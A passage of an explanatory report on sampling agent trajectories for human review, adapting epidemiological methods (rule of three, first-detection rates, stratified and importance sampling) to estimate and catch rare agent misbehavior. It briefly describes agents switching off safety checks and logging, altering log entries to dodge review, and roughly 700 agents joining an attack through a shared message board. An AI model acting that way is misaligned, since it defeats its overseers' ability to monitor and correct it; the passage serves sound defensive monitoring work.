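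The loss comes from reading runs in batches, not from their similarity alone. If the organization draws 2,000 trajectories at random from the whole day's log, similarity among each agent's runs doesn't make its estimate of that day's prevalence any worse. A forecast is less secure, because if every agent used the same prompt that day, even a very large sample would reveal little about how agents would behave with a different one.

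The value of ρ should be near 0 for independent failures that can happen to any agent, and high for a fault in one agent's memory. The organization can estimate ρ for common misbehavior by reading at least two trajectories from some agents. A new behavior will have too few cases to estimate ρ, so it is safer to spread the reviews over as many agents as possible.

### When to read whole groups

Sampling whole groups is still right when the misbehavior is visible only across several trajectories, or when reviewers want to measure how often agents adopt it from one another. To measure adoption, reviewers have to read both what one agent produced and what its recipients then did.

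Groups are also useful when no list of trajectories exists. A company may know which of its teams use agents but have no central log of their runs. It can draw 50 teams at random and ask each for its records, which gives every run by a listed team a known chance of selection. The estimate will be less precise than one from 2,000 individually sampled trajectories, but the company can calculate how much less.

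Cost may be another reason. A reviewer who has already studied an agent's code and instructions can read its next trajectory more cheaply. If that preparation costs as much as C reviews, the most precise estimate for the money comes from reading about

m = √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ)

trajectories per agent. With preparation worth five reviews and a ρ of 0.3, that is three or four, not ten.

Reading an entire group can quickly use up the review budget. For the Hugging Face intrusion, reading one trajectory from each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board would take 60% of the invented organization's daily budget. Reviewers could instead select the group, read 20 of its trajectories, and look at the files and messages its members share. In that incident, the message board would have been a good place to start.

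## How many trajectories to read to catch a growing problem early

Suppose a share p of a day's trajectories are cases, and reviewers choose trajectories at random. To find a case, a reviewer has to draw one and then recognize it, which happens with probability p × Se, where Se is the sensitivity of a full review. One review therefore finds nothing with probability 1 − p × Se, and n reviews all find nothing with probability (1 − p × Se)^n. The chance of finding at least one case is

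1 − (1 − p × Se)^n.

On the first day of the running example, p is 0.001%, Se is 80% and n is 2,000, so the chance is only 1.6%.

An organization can also choose the chance it wants, C, and solve for the number of reviews:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p × Se).

It takes about 37,400 reviews to have a 95% chance of catching a misbehavior with a prevalence of 0.01%, or 100 cases a day. Even perfect reviewers would need about 30,000. If the misbehavior is ten times as common, a tenth as many reviews are enough.

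The size of the population hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. An organization with 10 million trajectories a day would also need about 37,400 reviews to catch a prevalence of 0.01%. But the formula assumes reviewers draw each trajectory separately, not in batches from the same agents.

### What a clean sample rules out

If 2,000 reviews find no cases, the misbehavior could still occur in about 0.15% of trajectories. The usual upper limit is the prevalence at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing no cases. If the prevalence is p, a random sample of n trajectories contains no cases with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.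 A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can't rule out a 3% risk of it.

When reviewers miss some cases, the upper limit on the misbehavior rate rises to 3/(n × Se), where n is the number of trajectories reviewed without finding a case and Se is the share of real cases that reviewers catch. If they catch about 80%, the limit after 2,000 clean reviews is about 0.19%, or 1,900 cases a day among 1 million daily trajectories.

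Some false flags are inevitable, so a sample counts as clean here if a closer look confirms none of its flags. Veterinarians take the same approach when they try to show that a herd is free of a disease. They investigate every positive result until they can confirm or dismiss it, and so treat the false-positive rate of the whole process as zero, as *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains. The sensitivity then has to cover the whole process too. If the second reader wrongly dismisses one real case in ten, sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%, and the limit after a clean day rises to about 2,100 cases.

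If analysts can't examine positive results more closely, they can allow for some false positives in the calculation. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that sets a maximum number of positive results. If the count is at or below that maximum, analysts can still conclude that the disease is rarer than a chosen level.

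Veterinarians need such a level, called the design prevalence, because no sample can prove that a disease is completely absent. *Use of trachea-bronchial swab qPCR testing to confirm Mycoplasma hyopneumoniae seropositivity* describes sampling on a farm with 6,000 pigs. The researchers chose a design prevalence of 2.5% for a bacterium that infects pigs' lungs and assumed their test would detect 75% of infected animals. They took 162 samples, 18 at each of nine ages. By the formula above, 162 samples give a 95% chance of detecting the infection if 2.5% of the pigs have it.

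Population size starts to matter when the sample is a large part of the population. Reviewers don't read the same trajectory twice, so each innocent one they set aside makes the next draw slightly more likely to be a case. If d of N trajectories are cases, the chance of drawing none of them in n draws is

C(N − d, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* applies this formula to a shipment of 100 salamanders, 3 of them infected. An inspector who tests 50 has an 88% chance of including at least one infected animal, whereas the simpler formula gives 78%. The same correction would help an organization that reads half of the 100 daily runs with access to its payroll. It makes almost no difference when reviewers read one trajectory in 500.

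The chance that misbehavior is absent after a clean sample depends partly on how likely it was beforehand, so 95% confidence doesn't mean a 95% chance that it is absent. Suppose managers think there is a 10% chance that agents have begun switching off the safety check in 0.01% of runs, and a 90% chance that they never do. One clean day of 2,000 reviews should lower the managers' 10% estimate only to 8.6%, because reviewers would probably have missed misbehavior that rare. After 37,400 clean reviews, the estimate should be about 0.6%.

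The upper limit is also a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a 95% limit is meant to be cautious but can backfire when people use it in later decisions. An organization that planned its staffing around 1,900 cases after every clean day would be preparing for nearly the worst case. Even if it had considered every prevalence equally likely beforehand, its average estimate would be only about a third as high.

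### Why growth makes a fixed target misleading

Sample-size formulas for a fixed prevalence suit one-time tests, such as a veterinarian's test of a herd before a sale. They are less useful for agent monitoring, where reviewers sample every day and the prevalence changes. The organization in the running example would need 19 days to complete 37,400 reviews. By then the misbehavior will have grown from 10 cases a day to about 7,000, so the target of 100 will be long out of date. Reviewers will also almost certainly have found the misbehavior earlier.

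When a problem is growing, older clean reviews are weaker evidence that it is rare today, because they date from when the misbehavior was rarer or hadn't begun. After 30 clean days, applying the rule of three to all 60,000 reviews would give an upper limit of about 62 cases a day, which is far too low for a growing problem. In *Sampling for disease absence*, Bourhis, Gottwald and colleagues corrected the rule by giving older samples less weight. If prevalence grows by a factor of g between rounds, a clean sample from k rounds ago counts for only 1/g^k as much as one from today.

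In the running example, g is about 1.41 a day. The weights, starting with today and going back a day at a time, are 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and so on, and they never add up to more than 3.41. A run of clean days, however long, therefore gives no more evidence about today than 3.41 days of reviews. The limit never falls below about 550 cases a day, almost nine times the analyst's figure. To get it below that, the organization has to read more each day or make its reviews more sensitive.

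### How common the misbehavior is when reviewers first find it

The organization needs to know how common a growing misbehavior will probably be when reviewers first find it. *Estimating the incidence of an epidemic when it is first discovered* (Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues, 2012) addresses this problem for plant diseases. The resulting rule, restated in *A method of determining where to target surveillance efforts* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2017), is that the average prevalence at first detection equals the growth rate divided by the number of samples per day. *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2019) adds the sensitivity of the test.

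To derive the rule, suppose prevalence starts at p₀ and grows at rate r, so that after t days it is p₀e^(rt). If reviewers read n trajectories a day at a steady pace, they find cases at a rate of

n × Se × p₀e^(rt)

a day. Adding this up from the start until prevalence reaches p gives the average number of cases they will have found by then:

(n × Se / r) × (p − p₀).

When an event happens independently and the average count is m, the chance of no events is e^(−m). The chance that reviewers still haven't found a case when prevalence reaches p is therefore

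e^(−(p − p₀) × n × Se / r).

The increase in prevalence by first detection, p − p₀, therefore follows an exponential distribution with mean r / (n × Se).

In the running example, r is 0.35 a day and n × Se is 1,600, so the mean rise is about 0.022%, or 217 cases a day. Adding the original 10 gives a mean of about 227 cases a day at first detection. The median is about 160 cases a day, which the misbehavior reaches after 8 days. In one outbreak in twenty, reviewers find nothing in the first 12 days, by which time there are about 660 cases a day.

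Reviewers read one trajectory in 500 and catch 80% of the cases they read, so each case has a 1-in-625 chance of discovery. On average, 625 cases occur before reviewers find one, whether the misbehavior grows quickly or slowly. The formula in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* gives the same number if it leaves out delays. It also covers systems that wait for several detections. If managers wait until reviewers have found three cases, an average of 1,875 will have occurred by then, and the daily count will average about 660 instead of 227.

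Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues (2015), in *Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen*, tested the rule on simulated epidemics that spread through space and on data from real ones, and judged it robust. This is encouraging because real epidemics don't grow smoothly, but nobody appears to have tested the rule on agents. Its weakest assumption is probably that growth is smooth at the beginning. Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021), in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, stress that chance can greatly alter the early course of an epidemic. A new misbehavior may stay at a handful of cases for a week before it spreads quickly, so the forecast of the day of discovery is less reliable than the average of 625 cases.

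### More reviews, better reviews and faster growth

The table shows how the results change when one feature of the example changes.

| Change | Mean cases a day at first detection | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 227 | 160, after 8 days | 660, after 12 days |
| 4,000 reviews a day | 118 | 85, after 6 days | 330, after 10 days |
| 20,000 reviews a day | 32 | 25, after 3 days | 75, after 6 days |
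| Reviews catch every case | 183 | 130, after 7 days | 530, after 11 days |
| Reviews catch 40% of cases | 443 | 310, after 10 days | 1,300, after 14 days |
| Cases double every day | 443 | 310, after 5 days | 1,300, after 7 days |
| Cases double every week | 72 | 53, after 17 days | 195, after 30 days |

Doubling the review budget roughly halves the number of cases a day at discovery, but it saves only about two days because the misbehavior doubles in that time. Perfect reviewers would save little more than half a day. First detection depends only on the number of reviews times the share of cases reviewers catch (n × Se), so the organization would do better to buy 4,000 reviews that catch 60% of the cases they examine than 2,000 that catch all of them, provided it can handle the extra false flags.

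Reviewers find fast-growing misbehavior sooner, but it is more common by then. Slow growth gives the organization more time to respond, though the misbehavior can go unnoticed for weeks. If it stays at 10 cases a day, reviewers take an average of 62 days to find it.

One incident is weak evidence of whether a monitoring design is good. If two teams independently sample the same activity, one with 2,000 reviews a day and the other with 4,000, the smaller team will find the misbehavior first one time in three. Mastin and colleagues saw even wider variation in their 2019 simulations of two ways to inspect plants. At equal cost, prevalence at first detection was typically 1.9 times as high with one method as with the other, but the ratio in individual pairs of runs ranged from about 1/21 to 73, excluding the most extreme 5%.

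### A daily sample or a larger weekly one

The derivation assumes that reviewers work continuously. Reading one batch of 2,000 a day instead raises the mean by only about 1%. A weekly batch is much less effective against the misbehavior in the example, even with the same total number of reviews.

Suppose the organization reads 14,000 trajectories once a week, all from that day's log. If there are 100 cases that day, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one. But the misbehavior grows elevenfold between weekly reviews. If it is equally likely to start at any point in the week, the mean number of daily cases at first detection is about 360 instead of 227, and the 95th percentile is about 1,300 instead of 660. The median rises only from 160 to about 190, because a large batch sometimes falls early in the outbreak. For a misbehavior that doubles once a month, the two schedules perform almost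 equally well, so the organization can choose whichever is easier to run.

A team that samples once a week also has to decide which days to draw from. In the example, most of a week's cases occur in its last few days, so 14,000 trajectories from the last day contain on average more than twice as many cases as 14,000 from the whole week. But if reviewers never read the other six days, they could miss a fault in a job that runs only on Sundays.

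A single large batch is better when the organization needs assurance at one moment, such as just before it gives its agents access to a new system. Bourhis and colleagues found that, for the same total number of samples, a shorter program with larger rounds gave a tighter limit on undetected disease. In the running example, 14,000 clean reviews today put the upper limit on misbehavior at about 270 cases a day, while seven clean days of 2,000 reviews each put it at about 600. But if nobody reads anything for the next six days, the limit of 270 grows to about 2,100.

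### The cost of a delay

So far, we have assumed that reviewers read each trajectory as soon as the agent produces it. In practice, a long run may not reach the log until it ends, flagged trajectories may wait for a second reader, and a result that arrives on Friday evening may go unread until Monday. If D days pass between a run and the discovery that it is a case, the misbehavior will have grown by a further factor of e^(rD).

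In the running example, a two-day delay doubles every figure. The mean rises from 227 to about 450 cases a day, and to bring it back to about 227, the organization would have to double its review budget by paying for another 2,000 reviews a day. Cutting two days from the delay may be much cheaper.

Long delays can make even a large sample nearly useless. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemiologically-based strategies for the detection of emerging plant pathogens*, studied a strain of the bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa* that kills olive trees. By their estimate, infected trees show no symptoms for 313 days, and about 80% of trees are infected by the time 10% are visibly ill. Inspectors would have to look at 10,384 trees and find no symptoms to be 90% confident that fewer than 1% were infected. If symptoms appeared at once, about 230 trees would be enough. Misbehavior that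 doubles every two days grows much faster than this disease, so a review backlog of only 11 days would also multiply the required sample by about 45.

The growth rate therefore affects whether a faster but more expensive check is worth buying. Mastin and colleagues (2019) compared two ways to look for *Phytophthora ramorum*, a disease of trees and shrubs. Visual inspection cost £10 a plant, caught 65% of infections and worked from about 14 days after infection. A portable test cost £16, caught 53% and worked after about 3 days. The disease spread so slowly that it would grow by only about 4% in the 11 days between them. After allowing for this growth, they found that the test cost 1.9 times as much as visual inspection for equally early detection.

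Their comparison implies that the faster of two checks is better when its cost divided by its sensitivity is less than e^(rD) times the same figure for the slower check, where D is the number of days saved. For example, a $3 review that catches 80% of cases costs $3.75 per unit of sensitivity, and a $1 review that catches 50% costs $2, so the first is 1.9 times as expensive. If the $1 review takes two days longer, the $3 review is narrowly better for misbehavior that doubles every two days. If the misbehavior doubles every week, it grows by only 22% in two days, and the $1 review is clearly better.

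### A parallel in the search for new virus variants

Health agencies had a similar sampling problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could sequence the virus from only some of the people who tested positive, but wanted to find new variants while these were still rare. *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance* (Wohl, Lee and colleagues, 2023) works out how many sequences an agency would need, including when the available samples don't represent all infections.

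In one example, a variant causes 2% of infections. With a representative sample, an agency needs 149 sequences for a 95% chance of finding it. If people with the variant carry more virus, they may be slightly more likely to test positive and much more likely to provide a sample good enough to sequence. In the example, this raises the variant's share of usable samples to 2.7%, and the agency needs only 109 sequences.

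Wohl and colleagues also considered a variant that starts at one infection in 10,000 and grows at about 0.1 a day. An agency needs 158 sequences a day for a 95% chance of finding it within 30 days, when it would still cause only 0.2% of infections. To find it before it reaches 1%, which takes 47 days, the agency needs only 28 a day (196 a week). With the same bias toward the variant as before, 21 a day are enough. For the two unbiased cases, the plant-disease formula gives about 157 and 30 a day. Two groups studying very different organisms thus arrived at almost the same sample sizes, but both relied on the same basic theory of random sampling. Wohl and colleagues checked that theory with simulations but not field data.

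Bias can also delay detection. Suppose agents that switch off the safety check sometimes switch off logging too, so cases are half as likely as other runs to reach the log. The sample then contains half as many cases as it should, and the mean at first detection rises from 227 to about 440 a day. An organization that knew this ratio could correct its estimate of prevalence. In the variant example, multiplying the observed odds by 0.73 turns 2.7% back into 2%. But the organization can't know the ratio for a misbehavior that nobody has seen yet. Even for a familiar one, the ratio may shift when developers change the logging software, much as the spread of home tests could change which infections health agencies saw.

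### Where agents differ from infected plants

Plant scientists often have an estimate of how fast a disease spreads, but an organization has no such estimate for a new misbehavior. It should therefore plan for a range of growth rates, including some too fast for daily reviews.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, 53 agents posted on the new message board within three hours of its creation. Going from one agent to 53 in that time means the number doubled about every half hour. That pace could not last, because every agent in the organization would have joined before the end of the day, and growth soon slowed. An exponential forecast is therefore of little use here, and it is better to estimate how likely reviewers are to read at least one affected run.

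About 700 agents joined the attack. If each produced one trajectory, reviewers sampling at the rate in the running example would have had a 67% chance of catching at least one. To raise this to 95%, they would have had to read about one trajectory in 190, or 5,300 out of a million. So a random sample of the size in the example could well have missed the attack, even with no limit on how long reviewers took. To discover the attack promptly, they would also have had to read the trajectories within hours, while the agents were still working.

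A shared cause can also change many agents at once. If a faulty prompt makes one run in 5,000 misbehave from the moment it goes live, there are 200 cases on the first day, and reviewers have a 27% chance of finding one that day. On average, they need about three days to find the first case. If a new model version makes 1% of all runs misbehave, reviewers will almost certainly find a case in the first day's sample, but 10,000 cases will have occurred by the end of that day.

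A larger sample wouldn't prevent those 10,000 cases, but a gradual release could prevent most of them. Suppose the organization gives the new version only 1% of its runs on the first day, which is 10,000 trajectories, and spends half its review budget on them. Only about 100 cases would occur, and reviewers would catch about 8 of them on average.

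## Dividing the budget among groups of different risk

The calculations so far assumed that every trajectory was equally likely to be reviewed. But an organization usually has some idea of where misbehavior is likely, so it can divide its trajectories into groups before sampling and decide how many reviews each group gets. Statisticians call the groups strata and the method stratified sampling. Each trajectory belongs to exactly one stratum, and reviewers sample at random within each.

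### Useful strata for agents

A stratum is useful if misbehavior is likely to be more common there than elsewhere, and if the organization can use the log to identify which trajectories belong to it before anyone reads them. Agents shouldn't be able to change the log entries used to assign trajectories to strata, or an agent could move its own runs into a stratum that gets few reviews.

Tool permissions are an obvious way to define the groups. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules, while people still review actions that are irreversible, novel, high-impact or directed outside the organization. A category as broad as "can take actions" wouldn't narrow the search much. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, found that a growing majority let agents act, and called for finer categories.

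Irreversible actions are much rarer. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude classified nearly a million tool calls by outside customers' agents and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. The share of trajectories containing an irreversible action depends on how those actions are distributed. If each trajectory contains 50 actions, that share could be anywhere from less than 1% to 40%, so an organization has to measure it in its own trajectories.

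When agents share memory by writing to a common folder, one case of misbehavior may lead to others, so it is more urgent to find than a case in an isolated agent.

Model version is a useful way to group runs because one change can affect many agents at once. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends repeating tests based on past incidents and attacks whenever developers change the model, the memory policy or the software that connects the model to its tools. The runs that follow such a change also make a natural stratum. If a new version handles 1% of runs, a random sample of 2,000 would include only about 20 from that version.

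Task type affects both an agent's incentive to misbehave and how much supervision it gets. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, so an organization would probably need to subdivide that category.

Finally, a new deployment deserves its own stratum for the first few weeks because nobody knows how its agents will behave.

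Using all these properties together produces too many groups. With three levels of each, there are 243 combinations, and 2,000 reviews would allow about eight for each. Merging them into perhaps five to ten strata is more practical.

### Proportional and Neyman allocation

The simplest rule gives each stratum the same share of reviews as it has of trajectories. If stratum h contains N_h of the N trajectories, it gets

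n_h = n × N_h / N

of the n reviews. This is proportional allocation. Each stratum gets its fair share, but large, quiet strata take up most of the budget.

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, gave his name to a rule that minimizes the variance of the overall estimate:

n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ(N_g S_g),

where S_h is the standard deviation within stratum h and the sum runs over all strata. A stratum gets more reviews if it is large or if its trajectories differ a lot from one another. When each trajectory either is a case or isn't, S_h is √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the prevalence in the stratum. For rare misbehavior, this is close to √p_h.

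Suppose a new misbehavior occurs in 0.02% of trajectories, or 200 a day. Stratum A, which consists of agents with internet access and a shared memory, has 5% of all trajectories but 70% of these cases. A therefore has 140 cases among 50,000 trajectories, a prevalence of 0.28%, and the rest have 60 among 950,000, or about 0.006%. Multiplying each stratum's size by its standard deviation gives about 2,640 for A and 7,550 for the rest, so Neyman allocation gives A about 26% of the reviews.

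Stratum A gets far less than 70% because the other stratum is so large. An estimate has to cover all 950,000 trajectories in that stratum, and each case reviewers find there represents many others they didn't read.

If each review in stratum h costs c_h, the best number of reviews in that stratum is proportional to N_h S_h / √c_h, as Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) note in *TS-Neyman*. If trajectories in A cost four times as much to read as the rest, A's share of the reviews falls from 26% to about 15%.

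Neyman's rule requires standard deviations that nobody knows in advance. Estimates from a small first sample can be badly wrong when misbehavior is rare. With the 26% split, reviewers read about 1,480 trajectories a day outside A, and on nine days out of ten these include no cases. An analyst who relied on one such day's sample would estimate a standard deviation of zero outside A and stop reviewing 95% of the organization's activity. In experiments by Morikawa and colleagues, rules that relied directly on sparse first samples sometimes had errors more than ten times as large as those of better methods. They got better results when the allocation accounted for the uncertainty in each estimate.

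*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports a milder version of this problem. On one image dataset, Neyman allocation gave too few labels to images that a classifier seemed likely to get right, although its results on them varied a lot. Neyman allocation also gains little over proportional allocation when the strata have similar standard deviations. *Learning to Sample* (2019) explains that the best strata boundaries differ between the two rules, so an organization should draw its strata to suit the rule it will use.

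### Finding the first case calls for a different split

For first detection, the value of a review is the chance that it finds a case. In the example, a trajectory from A is about 44 times as likely to be a case as one from elsewhere. If the organization is sure of this, it should review only trajectories from A. Even if reviews in A cost four times as much, they would find about 11 times as many cases per dollar as reviews elsewhere.

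The table compares five splits of the 2,000 daily reviews. The second column gives the standard error of one day's estimate when the true number of cases is 200, assuming reviewers make no mistakes. The last two columns use the formula for first detection from the previous section, with the usual sensitivity of 80%.

| Share of reviews in A | Standard error, in cases a day | Mean cases a day at first detection if 70% of cases are in A | The same if no cases are in A |
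|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (proportional) | 316 | 227 | 227 |
| 26% (Neyman) | 228 | 66 | 290 |
| 50% | 253 | 40 | 420 |
| 90% | 537 | 27 | 2,070 |
| 100% | No valid estimate | 25 | Never found |

Neyman allocation gives the best estimate, but one day's sample is still too small to be much use, because the standard error is larger than the number of cases. After 30 days at a steady prevalence, the standard error would fall to about 42 cases a day, compared with 58 for proportional allocation.

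Putting half the reviews in A looks like a good compromise. If the organization is right about A, reviewers find the misbehavior at an average of 40 cases a day instead of 227, a difference of about five days of growth. If the misbehavior occurs only outside A, the average rises from 227 to 420, which is less than two days of growth. Moving the remaining reviews into A would lower the average only from 40 to 25 if the organization is right, and reviewers would miss any misbehavior outside A.

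The "never" holds only if the misbehavior stays outside A. Contagious misbehavior might eventually reach A through a shared file, and reviewers could find it there, but by then it could be widespread elsewhere.

### Why inspectors shouldn't visit only the riskiest orchards

Plant health inspectors also have to choose between likely and less likely places. Mastin, Gottwald and colleagues (2020), in *Optimising risk-based surveillance for early detection of invasive plant pathogens*, studied this choice for huanglongbing, a bacterial disease that has devastated Florida's citrus industry. They modeled the state as it was before the disease arrived, divided into one-kilometer squares, and ran 1,000 simulated epidemics, each until 1% of the citrus was infected.

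An algorithm then searched for the 20 squares where yearly inspections would be most likely to find the disease before that point. Inspectors would look at 50 trees in each square and recognize half of the detectably infected ones. The best arrangement placed the squares in eight separate clusters and caught 97% of epidemics in time. The 20 squares with the highest average infection were bunched in fewer places and did worse.

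Neighboring squares tended to become infected in the same epidemics, so inspecting a second high-risk square near the first mostly revealed epidemics that the first inspection would have found anyway. Inspecting a less risky but distant square could reveal an epidemic that had missed the first area.

Mastin and colleagues illustrate this with three sites and enough money to inspect two. In two epidemics out of three, both high-risk sites are infected and the low-risk site is not. In the third, only the low-risk site is infected. With a perfect test, inspecting both high-risk sites detects two epidemics out of three, while inspecting one high-risk site and the low-risk site detects all three. With a test that catches 80% of infections, the chances of detecting an epidemic are 64% and 80%, respectively. If the test catches less than 50% of infections, it is better to inspect both high-risk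 sites because a single inspection is too likely to miss the disease.

Random selection is still a poor substitute for targeting. For detection probabilities between 50% and 95%, the optimized inspections cost an average of about $3,600 a year, compared with about $7,500 for the best conventional targeting and $42,000 for random selection. These figures come from simulations, but the optimized plan nearly always outperformed the others even when the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong rate or pattern of disease entry.

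An organization has no comparable map of how misbehavior spreads among its agents, so it needs a simpler method. Mastin and colleagues (2017) argued that simple rules can be especially useful to decision-makers, and their method for choosing among groups of plants didn't need a complex simulation. The best conventional method in the 2020 study multiplied a site's risk of infection from outside by its density of citrus, which affects how far the disease can spread from there. An organization could similarly multiply the chance that misbehavior starts in a group of agents by the number of other agents the group can reach.

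The risk map should also cover more than one problem. *A probabilistic census-travel model to predict introduction sites* describes a citrus survey that covers several diseases at once, which experts can rank by importance. A reviewer can likewise check for many kinds of misbehavior in one reading, and a group unlikely to produce one kind may be likely to produce another.

### Two meanings of "70% of cases"

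The citrus study shows that the running example is ambiguous. If A holds 70% of new cases, every outbreak might have 70% of its cases in A and the rest in the other stratum, so reviewers could find any outbreak by looking only in A. Or 70% of outbreaks might occur entirely in A and 30% entirely outside it. Past records could look much the same in both situations.

If each outbreak stays in one stratum, an outbreak in stratum h grows by an average of r × N_h / (n_h × Se) cases a day before reviewers find it, where r is the growth rate and Se the sensitivity of a review. If a share a_h of outbreaks occurs in stratum h, the average over all outbreaks is lowest when n_h is proportional to √(a_h × N_h). This puts 26% of the reviews in A, the same as Neyman allocation. Outbreaks then average about 123 cases a day at first detection, compared with 149 when half the reviews are in A and 227 when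 the split is proportional. If all the reviews were in A, reviewers would miss 30% of outbreaks.

The best split also depends on how early the organization needs to find the problem. If it must find it before there are 50 cases a day, putting every review in A succeeds 68% of the time and an even split 62%. If it only needs to find it before there are 1,000 cases a day, putting every review in A succeeds 70% of the time, an even split 97%, and a split with a tenth of the reviews in A more than 99%. Even 200 reviews a day in A would almost certainly catch an outbreak there before it reached 1,000 cases a day, so the remaining reviews are more useful outside A.

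Putting the whole budget into one stratum is best only if new misbehavior always reaches that stratum, or if finding some outbreaks very early matters more than missing others. An organization rarely knows whether misbehavior will spread over several strata or stay in one, so splitting the budget among strata is usually safer.

### Sampling by score and correcting for it

An organization can give each trajectory its own chance of selection, based on a screen's score, instead of relying on a few strata. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest samples content this way. Every day, Pinterest estimates what share of users' views went to content that broke a given rule. An AI model labels the sampled items, and people check some of its decisions.

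Each item gets a weight that determines its chance of selection:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where C is the number of views and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how much the views and the score matter. With γ at 0, the score has no effect. The small positive number ε keeps items with very low scores from dropping out of the draw. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content isn't left out. The chance p of choosing an item on any one draw is its weight divided by the total weight of all items.

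A sample like this contains far too much suspicious content to represent the platform. To correct for that, analysts divide by each item's chance of selection. If Y is 1 for an item that breaks the rule and 0 for one that doesn't, the estimated prevalence is

Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p),

where both sums run over the sampled items. An item that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts for a tenth as much. For agents, C can be 1 for every trajectory, unless the organization wants some to count more than others.

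The same correction works for strata. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 trajectories from A and 1,000 from the rest. A trajectory in A has a 1-in-50 chance of selection, so its sampling weight, one divided by that chance, is 50. Outside A, the chance is 1 in 950 and the weight is 950. If reviewers confirm three cases in A and none elsewhere, the estimate is 150 cases that day, or about 190 after allowing for the 20% that reviewers miss. Without the weights, three cases in 2,000 reviews would give an estimate of 1,500 a day.

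The weighted estimate is unbiased, or right on average, but it can still mislead on a given day. If 60 of the day's cases lie outside A, reviewers will draw one of them only about once in 16 days, and the estimate will jump by 950 when they do. False flags cause larger errors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, reviewers would wrongly flag about 10 trajectories outside A, which the weights would turn into 9,500 nonexistent cases. Analysts should therefore count only confirmed cases or correct for the error rates.

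Pinterest tracks how much precision it loses to uneven weights by calculating an effective sample size. If a is an item's views divided by its chance of selection, this is

(Σa)² / Σa².

The effective sample size equals the actual sample size when all values of a are equal. In the example with 1,000 reviews in each stratum, it is about 1,100 instead of 2,000.

The effective sample size is a rough guide and can make a good design look bad. An even split is less precise than a random sample for measuring something unrelated to the strata, such as average trajectory length, but more precise for measuring misbehavior concentrated in A. For the 200 cases in the earlier example, it is as precise as a random sample of about 3,100. An organization should therefore also check the margin of error for the misbehavior it cares about.

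Pinterest has more than a year of daily results. In three policy areas, it found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations when it used the risk scores as when it sampled by views alone, for the same number of labels. It labeled between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day, depending on the area, and could reliably detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next. Dobi and colleagues treat these detection figures as best-case because real day-to-day changes aren't independent.

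They also report that less accurate scores usually widen the margin of error without biasing the estimate. To check this, Pinterest calculates prevalence with both the old and new scores when it updates the model that produces them. The two estimates should agree within their margins of error.

This is reassuring for known problems but less so for new ones, because Pinterest's scores come from models built to detect the kinds of content it is measuring. If a new kind of agent misbehavior scored very low, reviewers would rarely draw a case. The estimate would still be right on average, because it would be very high on the rare day they drew one, but until then they would have seen no cases of the misbehavior.

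### Using strata to limit the damage from bad scores

Errors in the scores are likely to follow a pattern. For example, a new model version might phrase its reasoning differently, so that a screen built for the old version gives low scores to all of the new version's runs. If the organization samples by score alone, a version that handles 10% of the runs might get only 1% of the reviews.

Stratified importance sampling prevents this by fixing the number of reviews for each stratum first and using the scores only to choose within it. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) sets that number in proportion to the stratum's size, because the variances needed for Neyman allocation are unknown before labeling. If each version were a stratum, the new version would get 200 of the 2,000 reviews however low its scores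 were. Analysts use the selection probabilities to estimate prevalence within each stratum, then average the estimates, weighted by stratum size.

The researchers tested the method on estimating how often a classifier makes mistakes. The table shows the mean squared error of simple random sampling divided by that of the method, so a figure above 1 is an improvement.

| Data | Labels | Strata alone | Scores alone | Both |
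|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Proprietary data, with model version in the strata | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| The same proprietary data | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

In the breast cancer data, the scores were a poor guide, and using them alone gave a worse estimate than random sampling, but adding strata gave a better one. In the MNIST data, strata alone didn't help, but adding them to the scores gave a slightly better estimate than the scores alone.

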